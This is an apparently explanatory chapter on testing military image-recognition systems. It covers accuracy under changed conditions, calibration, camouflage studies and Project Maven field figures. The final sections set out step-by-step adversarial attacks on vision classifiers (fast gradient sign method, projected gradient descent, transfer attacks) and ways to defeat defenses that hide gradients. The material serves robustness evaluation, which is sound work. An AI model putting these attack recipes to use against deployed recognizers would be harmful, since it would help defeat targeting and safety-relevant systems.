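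### What larger models have changed

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a new set of about 10,000 test pictures. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) explains that these pictures came from the same website and period as those in the original ImageNet test and were collected by the same procedure. Networks still scored lower on the new set. People's scores do not drop in this way, according to Jatho and Kroll's essay on military uses of AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Part of a network's high score can therefore depend on peculiarities of the test set that nobody intended or noticed.

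Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, presented the other test, ImageNet-C. They used programs to damage ImageNet pictures in 75 ways, with effects such as noise, blur and artificial weather. They found almost no improvement in relative robustness from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNets. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who considered the test too harsh for many applications, because it treats the damage in each picture as new to the system, even when the system has already processed many pictures with the same damage. A camera in fog, for instance, may produce foggy pictures for hours, which gives the system time to adapt.

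Models trained on huge web collections later did very well on ImageNet-C, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that those collections already contain plenty of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. The test images were therefore no longer out of distribution, which would mean they were unlike anything in the training set. So they invented six distortions too strange to be common on the web. One rebuilds the original picture as a mosaic of small pictures of other things, and another covers it with scraps of other pictures, like stickers. They tested 58 models, and 19 students in a laboratory, on 16 categories.

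| Accuracy (%) | All six distortions | Mosaic | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9 | 28.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 36.5 |
| EVA-G, the best model overall | 67.5 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 29.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 35.7 |

The best large models outperformed people on distortions that were probably absent from their training data, which weakens any claim that recognizers always fail on unfamiliar images. At the strongest setting, the stickers hid about 92% of the object, and some models still named it, probably from what remained of the background. Background clues help with web pictures, where fish are usually in water, but they help much less against a commander who chooses where to park. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's, so a tester can't tell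 by eye which pictures will be hard for the machine.

Odd poses have become less of a problem too, at least for some models. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed rotated 3D objects to people and models and offered two names for each. People with unlimited time were right 98.9% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, reached 97.7%. The best of five networks built only for vision reached 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 and Claude models also did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. The researchers had picked about half the rotated views because another network got them wrong, which may have made the test unfairly hard for machines. Even on the other half, the best vision-only network scored 82%.

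Nobody outside Google can easily tell whether Gemini did well because its training images included many odd poses or because it had learned something more general about rotation. Some results suggest the general ability is still weak. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) showed models two written characters and asked whether the second was a rotated copy of the first. With printed letters, GPT-5.2 recognized only 53% of the true copies and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Models did much better with photographs than with sketches, which suggests they relied on recognizing the object rather than on its geometry. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open-source models could usually tell that an object had turned (84%), but were close to guessing when asked roughly how far (39%, against 33% by chance and 89% for people). According to *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), models can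 often read a rotated picture but can't predict what a rotation will produce.

These are not recognition failures, because a detector can label a truck correctly without working out how far it has turned. But if a model can't work out an unseen view from the views it has, its success with odd poses probably depends on having been trained on similar ones. The training images probably include such poses for ordinary objects found on the web, but may not for a new missile launcher. None of these tests involved an opponent who calculates changes to fool the model, which is a separate danger.

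### Building a coverage table

An evaluator can look for the gaps systematically by recording, for every image, the category, viewpoint, sensor, season, background and any alteration to the object. The threat model supplies the entries for the last column, such as nets, paint and false covers. The evaluator then counts the images for each combination, keeping training and test images apart. A few rows might look like this, with invented numbers:

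| Category | Viewpoint | Sensor | Season | Background | Alteration | Training images | Separate vehicles | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Overhead | Color camera | Summer | Concrete | None | 6,200 | 9 | 310 |
| Launcher | Overhead | Color camera | Summer | Trees | None | 140 | 2 | 0 |
| Launcher | Overhead | Color camera | Winter | Trees | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launcher | Oblique | Infrared | Summer | Concrete | Net | 35 | 1 | 4 |
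| Truck | Overhead | Color camera | Summer | Concrete | None | 90 | 40 | 5 |

The table has a column for separate vehicles because a single video can supply thousands of nearly identical frames. The 6,200 pictures in the first row show only nine launchers, and the AlexNet experiment suggests that they may do little to help a model recognize a tenth.

The recognizer may still work on images with a zero in the training column if they resemble others it was trained on. A zero in the test column means that nobody has checked whether it works. The second row is easy to misjudge because the developers trained on launchers under trees but included none in the test, so the published accuracy doesn't measure how well the recognizer performs on them.

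The evaluator can also use the table to find shortcuts, by comparing categories as well as looking for zeros. The collection has 6,200 pictures of launchers on concrete and only 90 of trucks on concrete, so a network could easily learn to treat concrete as evidence for a launcher. Adding pictures of trucks on concrete and of launchers elsewhere would weaken this shortcut, while adding more of launchers on concrete would strengthen it.

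Each added property multiplies the number of combinations. Five categories, four viewpoints, three sensors, four seasons, five backgrounds and six alterations make 7,200 cells, so 150,000 images spread evenly would put about 21 in each. ObjectNet has 600 combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation for every category but only about 160 pictures per category, so most of its cells are empty. A practical compromise is to count two properties at a time, which reduces the 7,200 cells to 301. That would show that no launcher picture dates from winter, but it could miss a gap that involves three properties. For example, a collection with no launchers under nets in winter might still have launchers under nets, launchers in winter and other vehicles under nets in winter, so none of those pairs would have a count of zero.

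Since nobody can fill every cell, the evaluator should start with those the adversary can reach most easily. A crew can move under trees with almost no effort, while building a convincing false cover takes work. Web pictures seldom help, because people rarely upload badly lit photographs or awkward views. *OOWL500* (2021) addressed this by using drones to photograph objects from a fixed set of angles. For altered surfaces, *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) showed models real objects alongside 3D-printed copies with a similar shape but a different texture, color and material. This method would suit decoys.

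If a recognizer is built on a large commercial model, the evaluator usually can't see the training images, so the training columns stay blank and only the test columns are useful.

### Changes that nobody has listed

An evaluator can use the table to find a gap only if somebody has thought of the row and the column. If the listed alterations are nets, paint and false covers, the evaluator can find out that the collection has no painted launchers in winter. But if a crew disguises its launcher in a fourth way, the table has no cell for it, and the collection could lack examples of that disguise even if every cell were full. Adding a row labeled "other" wouldn't help, because nobody can photograph a representative sample of disguises that nobody has thought of yet.

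Careful designers run into the same limit. Barbu and colleagues controlled rotation, viewpoint and background, but acknowledge that other patterns remained in their pictures. For example, people held some kinds of objects more often than others, and some categories tended to have particular colors. Li and colleagues set out to test the models on unexpected distortions, but could test only the six they had thought of.

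Success on the listed changes is also weak evidence that a system will handle other changes. Jatho and Kroll note that models trained on one kind of image distortion can match people on it without getting better at any other kind. They add that a system still gives an answer when a situation fits none of the patterns it has learned, just as the classifier has to label a haystack as truck, launcher or empty ground.

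## Measuring accuracy on military images when conditions change

A coverage table shows where a recognizer might fail. Testing whether it does requires running it on labeled images from the new conditions and counting the errors. Armed forces rarely publish such tests. Most public accuracy figures come from an officer's remarks or a journalist's sources, often without the number of images or the scoring rule, so the same percentage can mean different things.

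### A missile detector and a second sensor

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

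The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the errors. Testing the new sensor at the old angle and the old sensor at the new angle would have helped separate their effects. A missile has a very different outline from above than from the side, so Defense One's phrase "subtle tweak" understates the change. Much smaller tilts caused errors in the experiments by Alcorn and colleagues.

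Defense One doesn't give the number of images, the score under the original conditions or a definition of "right". The definition matters because an air force would respond very differently to missed missiles than to false alarms. The program may have found only a quarter of the missiles, or only a quarter of its reports may have been correct, in which case it could have found every missile and raised three false alarms for each one.

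Later retellings have made the test sound closer to combat than it was. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, carried by Air Force Times, Livingstone (2026) describes the 25% figure as the result "in real conditions", but the original account mentions only a switch to a second sensor during a test.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of failure occurs when too many of the training images come from one vantage point. An air force can't easily photograph more Russian or Chinese missiles the way makers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians.

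### Comparing confidence with results

Simpson was more concerned that the program had been "confidently wrong" than that its accuracy was low. A system's calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. In a perfectly calibrated system, 70% of the boxes marked with 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds for every other confidence level.

To measure this, a tester runs the system on labeled images and sorts its answers into groups by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each group, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers. A common summary adds up the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

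calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

If every answer in the Air Force test had a confidence of 90%, there was only one group, and the calibration error was |0.90 − 0.25| = 0.65, or 65 percentage points. If 90% was instead the average of different confidence levels, the error was at least 65 points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so groups with too little confidence can't offset groups with too much the way they can in an overall average.

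Because of this canceling, an overall average can also hide poor calibration. Suppose a system gives half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 50%, and is right 70% of the time in both groups. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But its calibration error is 20 points, and its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

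Calibration is separate from accuracy. A program that was right 25% of the time and reported 25% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. It would still be a poor missile detector, but its users would know not to rely on it.

Ordinary training does little to make a model's confidence match its accuracy on unfamiliar images. The loss keeps falling as the probability assigned to the correct category approaches 100%, so training pushes the model toward high confidence on the training images. Nothing in the procedure lowers its confidence on images unlike them.

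Developers can sometimes improve calibration without changing any answers by dividing all the category scores by the same number before applying the softmax. With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the truck example, dividing by two lowers the confidence from 67% to 51% but leaves "truck" as the answer. But developers choose the divisor by checking it against labeled images, so it suits the conditions in those images. A divisor that made the Air Force program's confidence accurate for slanted views might have done little for views from above.

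A detector's calibration usually covers only the boxes it draws. A launcher it misses has no box and therefore no confidence score. A detector could be right about 90% of the boxes to which it assigns 90% confidence and still miss most of the launchers in the picture.

### Why a confident error is harder to catch

Analysts who review a detector's output often can't check every box carefully, so they may use confidence to decide where to look. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes, of which 250 are right, and analysts carefully check only those with a confidence below 80%. If the detector marks every box 25%, the analysts check them all and have a chance to catch the 750 errors. If it marks every box 90%, its accuracy is the same, but the analysts check none of the boxes and miss all 750 errors.

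A high confidence score can also mislead an analyst who examines the image herself. Suppose the system wrongly labels a blurred shape a launcher, with 90% confidence. Before seeing that score, she gives the shape a one in four chance of being a launcher, or odds of 1 to 3. If she then treats the score as independent evidence worth odds of 9 to 1, she multiplies the two and gets 9 to 3, or a 75% chance. A score of 50% would have been worth odds of 1 to 1 and left her estimate unchanged.

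In practice, analysts don't multiply odds, and some distrust the system whatever confidence score it gives. But the score can help them only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. An evaluator should measure calibration again under each new condition, because a good result on the old images doesn't show that the system's confidence scores are calibrated on the new ones.

### Maven from the desert to the jungle and the snow

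The longest public record concerns Project Maven. Much of it comes from the reporter Katrina Manson, author of the 2026 book *Project Maven*. The program's first recognizers went to Somalia in 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that more than half of their detections were wrong. Their precision was therefore below 50%, but precision does not measure how many people and vehicles the system missed.

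These early systems examined each video frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off, as Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Flicker makes a score harder to interpret. If a recognizer marks a truck in 60 of 100 frames, its recall is 60% when counted by frame and 100% when counted by truck. Journalists have published percentages for Maven without saying which way they were counted.

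Bloomberg reported the best-known accuracy figures in 2024. According to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Livingstone adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These figures describe software that is more than two years old, so they don't measure the present system's accuracy.

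Even as history, the comparison with people needs care, because it isn't clear whether the analysts and the software worked on the same images, or how long the analysts had. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% may therefore describe one group of analysts at one task. The team also objected, reasonably, that such comparisons were unfair, because software can search far more ground than people can and leave them to check what it finds. A recognizer that finds 60% of the vehicles in an area where nobody would otherwise have looked is useful, provided that it doesn't produce more false alarms than analysts can check.

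*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometer long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometers would produce 1,000 incorrect detections. By comparison, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 targets to Ukraine on its record day, according to Kraus.

The same review reports that the military's recognition models dropped from a 70% success rate in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson gave The Wire China a similar figure of "30 percent accuracy or lower", but said that the objects were different as well as the background. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that the models relied on the background than it would be if only the background had changed. Photographing the same vehicles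 in both places would have separated the two causes.

In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognize objects in the snow, Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). They also had trouble with tanks and couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were useless for judging whether a strike had succeeded. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had their contractors retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. Scores then began to recover, though Manson gives no final figure.

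The team also narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. With that many candidates, some will score well on a given set of images by luck. If the team chose algorithms by their scores on one set, it would have needed a fresh set to measure their accuracy fairly.

### Looking for newer numbers

No newer official accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs the imagery side of the program, claims "high accuracy" in NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The agency has also created evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a document that describes a model and its testing. It has accredited two models, one in Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation is a good sign, but an outsider would need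 the scores for each condition to know whether the Philippine problem could recur. Reporters can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests because, as Kraus notes, the project has been exempt for years.

Written standards don't guarantee good testing either. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog published a survey of Pentagon AI projects, including some for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. Officials acknowledged that projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

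The most recent account of performance at sea is mixed. In 2023, the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. It has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognize a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

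In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson considers the technology mature and argues that the remaining problem is adoption. He is referring to detecting changes from a known baseline and following objects over time. Software could do both well over a familiar airfield and still fail after a move to another climate, so his view is compatible with the field reports. It leaves open how far accuracy would fall in the first days of a war somewhere new.

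Casualty figures can't replace accuracy data, because they don't show how often the recognizer was wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the United States introduced AI into its targeting. But the number and type of strikes also affect harm, and the special operators who first received Maven's software there found it useless and disconnected it. A rise in harm is still a reason to demand accuracy data.

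### Military vehicles under branches, nets and special covers

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organization, and Radboud University ran a much better documented test. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) took a detector that other developers had trained on large public collections and trained it further on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage, 24 for each of 15 types.

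They then tested it on seven of these types, including the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks. The comparison set had 190 photographs of vehicles without camouflage. The camouflaged set had 303 photographs from the web: 93 with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multispectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from both the eye and other sensors, such as infrared cameras. The researchers found multispectral examples for only four of the seven types.

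Their score, mean average precision, measures how well a detector finds vehicles, names them and draws boxes in the right place. For each vehicle type, the tester gradually lowers the confidence threshold and averages the precision over all levels of recall. The tester repeats this with increasingly strict rules for how closely a box must fit, then averages the results across rules and vehicle types. A perfect detector scores 100, but a score of 57 doesn't mean the detector found 57% of the vehicles.

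| Images used in training | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Plus photographs with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Plus edits by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Plus edits by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Plus edits by Qwen after extra training | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

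In the first row, foliage lowered the detector's score by about 32 points, netting by 26 and multispectral camouflage by 11, though the last comparison is rough because it involves fewer types. Stein and colleagues explain that branches and nets break up a vehicle's outline, while multispectral camouflage mostly changes its surface and leaves the shape visible. This fits Burgert and colleagues' emphasis on local shapes, but models for aerial images relied more on texture, so the order could be different in drone images.

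To reduce the loss in accuracy, the team used two AI image editors, Qwen and Flux, to add camouflage to the training photographs. In the best mixture, a quarter of the training images were edited. With Qwen's edits, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, which recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost. The score on vehicles without camouflage hardly changed. Larger shares of edited images generally gave worse results. A detector trained only on Flux's edits scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles, apparently because it had learned the editor's flaws along with the camouflage.

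Training the detector on photographs with crude black bars across them, which look like no camouflage in use, recovered 5.8 points. So part of the benefit came simply from training on partly hidden vehicles. This is encouraging for detecting vehicles under disguises that nobody has listed, since training on one kind of obstruction helped with others. But the bars helped only a little with foliage, and not at all with multispectral camouflage.

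Qwen's edits didn't help with multispectral camouflage either, probably because such pictures are rare in its training data. The researchers trained Qwen further on 14 pairs of images, each showing a vehicle with and without the camouflage. When edits from the retrained version made up half of the training images, the multispectral score reached 79.8, but the score for all camouflage was only 64.9. In this small study, preparing for one kind of camouflage somewhat lowered the scores on others.

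The researchers tested one detector and trained each version three times. Some scores varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles remained clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, and six of the seven types have a barrel, turret, hull and tracks. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a detector on a drone could find a netted tank from far above, which may be harder.

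### Conditions that nobody chose and conditions that an enemy chooses

Neither the Philippine jungle that Maven faced nor the sensor change in Simpson's test, which the Air Force made itself, was an attempt to deceive the recognizer. A camouflage net is different because a crew puts it up to avoid being seen. But the crews in the Dutch test photographs were not trying to fool the detector being tested, and none of them tried several covers against it and kept the one that worked best. The study therefore measures the effect of ordinary camouflage, which is harder for a recognizer to handle than a random change in appearance but may be much easier than a disguise chosen for that recognizer.

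Accidental changes can still reveal a lot about what an enemy could do. If the enemy can bring about a condition, or wait for it, then

worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy in that condition

because the enemy always has the option of using it. If a recognizer finds 30% of vehicles in snow, an army that can delay its move until it snows can hold the recognizer to 30% or less. No clever disguise is necessary. A large drop can also point to a weakness that works at other times of the year. If snow hurts because it hides the tracks and wheels, a cover that hides them in summer might work too.

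The limit applies only to conditions the enemy can cause or wait for, so an evaluator can record which of the two, if either, is possible for each tested condition. The enemy can't choose which sensor the Air Force flies, but an enemy crew might park where the only clear view is from straight above.

A small drop in accuracy doesn't show that a recognizer can withstand deliberate deception. One that loses only two points in fog, rain and dusk may still fail against a camouflage net. Weather tends to blur or darken the whole picture, while a net can break up a vehicle's outline and leave everything around it sharp. Similarly, in the Dutch results, a tester who had photographs only of multispectral camouflage would have reported a loss of about 11 points and might have called the detector fairly robust, even though the loss would have been about 32 points against a crew using branches.

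Snow also doesn't change in response to retraining, so the scores could recover once the American team had the right images from Ukraine. Those images showed tanks in a column on a road, but opponents who expect cameras overhead behave differently. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He considers it effective in large offensives, where the targets are in the open.

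Matviyuk gave no test details, and he was describing different software from Maven. Livingstone writes that the Pentagon's data support Matviyuk's claim, but those figures cover overall accuracy and bad conditions such as weather, and don't isolate the effect of camouflage. To measure what a reacting enemy could achieve, testers have to let someone change the disguises after seeing which ones the recognizer gets wrong.

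## Computing the smallest changes that cause errors

A computer can search for failures much faster than a camouflage crew can, as long as it may edit the image file directly. The result is an adversarial example, an image that somebody has deliberately altered to cause an error, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They looked for the smallest change *r* that would make a network *f* give an image *x* a particular wrong label:

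minimize the size of *r*, such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = the wrong label

Every pixel also had to stay between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Nobody can find the exact smallest change for a large network, so the researchers used a standard optimization program to find an approximate answer. It succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet labeled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

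Random changes cause far fewer errors than calculated ones. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with calculated changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise more than 15 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but about half still got the right label.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the difference with the simplest possible recognizer. It multiplies each pixel *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the products. Suppose a positive total means "launcher" and a negative one means "truck". An adversary may change each pixel by at most a small amount ε (epsilon), up or down. If *η*ᵢ is the change to pixel *i*, then

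new score = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢ*η*ᵢ

To make the score fall as far as possible, the adversary darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then lowers the score by ε times the absolute size of its weight:

largest drop in score = ε × Σ|*w*ᵢ| = ε × number of pixels × mean absolute weight

For a picture with 10,000 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.03, the largest drop in the score is 0.03 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 3. This drop lowers a launcher's score from 2 to −1, so the recognizer classifies it as a truck. No pixel changes by more than 3% of the brightness range, or about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

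If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the effects cancel. If every weight is 0.01 in size, the score typically changes by 0.03 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.03, a hundredth of the change the adversary achieved. The adversary's advantage also grows with the number of pixels. With four times as many pixels and the same mean weight size, the adversary could lower the score by 12, while the typical effect of random changes would only double to 0.06.

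Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by up to 0.25, which is a large change but left the digits readable.

A neural network changes negative results to zero between layers, so it isn't linear overall. But as long as no result switches between zero and a positive value, its scores change linearly with the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers prefer nearly linear networks because they are easy to train, and that being nearly linear also makes them easy to fool.

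### Two test algorithms

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear around the image. A tester with full access to the network follows these steps:

1. Run a labeled image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. For every pixel, compute how a slight increase in brightness would affect the loss. These slopes together make up the gradient. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed.
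3. Add ε to every pixel with a positive slope and subtract ε from every pixel with a negative one.
4. If a pixel is now outside the valid range, set it to the nearest valid value, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.
5. Run the altered image through the network and record whether the answer is still right.

As a formula, step 3 is

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at *x*)

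At an ε of 0.25, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' neural networks mislabeled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

This method takes one large step in a direction computed at the start. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network's behavior often changes along the way. An image and its altered version usually lay on different linear pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This contradicts an assumption behind the linear explanation, although the method still finds plenty of errors. It also suggests that a tester should recompute the slopes during the search, which projected gradient descent does:

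1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient for the current version of the image.
3. Change each pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and count an error if any version along the way fooled the network.
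6. Start again from other random points, in case the first search got stuck.

For a targeted attack, the tester computes the loss for the desired wrong label and changes the image in the direction that lowers it. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, limited each pixel's change to 16/255 and took 300 steps of 1/255. A pixel can reach the limit in 16 steps, which leaves many steps for reversing earlier changes. Researchers still use the basic method on current models. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) compares it with random noise on open models, including Gemma-4.

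### Reporting robust accuracy

The usual result of such a test is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the recognizer labels correctly both before and after the attack. If the tester uses several attacks, an image counts only if the recognizer labels it correctly after every one. Suppose a recognizer labels 90 of 100 images correctly before any attack. One attack causes errors on 40 of these 90, and a second attack also causes errors on 40, with 25 images in both groups. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, but the two cause errors on 55 different images, so the correct figure is 35%.

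Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two categories. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square blocks of pixels at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, so it needs the network's output scores but no gradient. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. They also fixed all the settings in advance, so a developer can't make a defense look better by choosing too few steps.

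*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the public leaderboard RobustBench, which then covered more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. The second figure matters because another attack may have found errors that AutoAttack missed.

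A robust accuracy of 60% means little without the test images, the limit on changes and the attacks used. The same model might score 80% when each pixel may change by 2/255 and 30% when it may change by 8/255. A test report should also give the model's accuracy on the unchanged images, because its robust accuracy can't be higher than that.

### Why attacks work on other models

An attack computed on a substitute network may also work on the real target, even if the two networks learned from different images. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting 60,000 training digits in half and training separate networks on each half. Changes computed for a network trained on the first half produced a 5.9% error rate in a network trained on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, compared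 with 2.7% for equally large random noise.

The linear explanation accounts for much of this. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an attack needs only roughly the right direction, and that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. In the example with 10,000 pixels, suppose a second recognizer's weights are the same size as the first's and have the same sign on 75% of the pixels. The attack then lowers the second recognizer's score through 75% of the pixels and raises it through the other 25%. The score falls by half as much as the first recognizer's did, from 2 to 0.5, so the second recognizer still labels the image a launcher. If the adversary doubles ε, the score falls to −1.

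Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether different models make the same mistakes. They altered digits to fool a neural network, then tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% for a random choice among the nine wrong digits. For a model of a very different design, the figure was 54.3%. Shared linear behavior therefore explains many of the shared errors, but probably not all.

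### Tests that a weak recognizer can pass

Both algorithms rely on the gradient, so a defense can appear to stop them by making the gradient useless. Suppose the developers of the 10,000-pixel recognizer round every pixel to the nearest of 16 brightness levels before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so nearly every slope is zero. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the image unchanged, and the tester reports that no attack succeeded.

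Rounding the pixel values doesn't remove the weakness. The levels are about 0.067 apart, so if the pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 0.03 moves roughly 45% of the pixels to the next level. Those pixels change by the full 0.067 and the others don't change, so the average change is still 0.03 per pixel, and the score still falls by about 3. An adversary can find this attack by ignoring the rounding when computing the slopes.

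Jia and colleagues tested the same kind of rounding on six commercial models. It reduced their attack's success rate only from 85.5% to 77.8%. They computed the attack on substitute networks, so the rounding couldn't interfere with the gradients they used.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this problem was. It examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed resistance to attackers with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the paper appeared at another conference three months after the defenses did.

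The seven defenses hid the gradient in three ways, and an attacker can get around each. Some used a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker can run the real defense but substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. Others changed the image or the network at random on every run, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Still others passed the image through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrank almost to zero or became enormous. The attacker can avoid those calculations by rewriting the problem in different variables.

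Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a tester suspicious.

| Test result | Why it suggests a hidden gradient |
|---|---|
| One large step causes more errors than many small ones | The longer search should do at least as well |
| Attacks computed on another model work better than attacks with full access | Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker weaker |
| Random changes cause errors that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack should be the better search |
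| Accuracy stays the same when the limit on changes rises | A higher limit still allows all the smaller changes |
| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit at all | The attacker could replace the whole picture |

The second check can also reveal a partial improvement. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a model that does very well against full-access attacks and fairly well against black-box ones may have both a hidden gradient and some real robustness.

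A defense can pass all five checks and still hide its gradients, so a tester also needs an attack designed for that particular defense. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defenses that add random noise inside the network and warned that researchers had begun to treat the checklist as a sufficient test.

### Why more images don't solve the problem

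Gaps in the training images explain many failures on unusual poses and backgrounds. But slightly changing an ordinary picture can produce an adversarial example even in categories with many training images, and researchers disagree about why.

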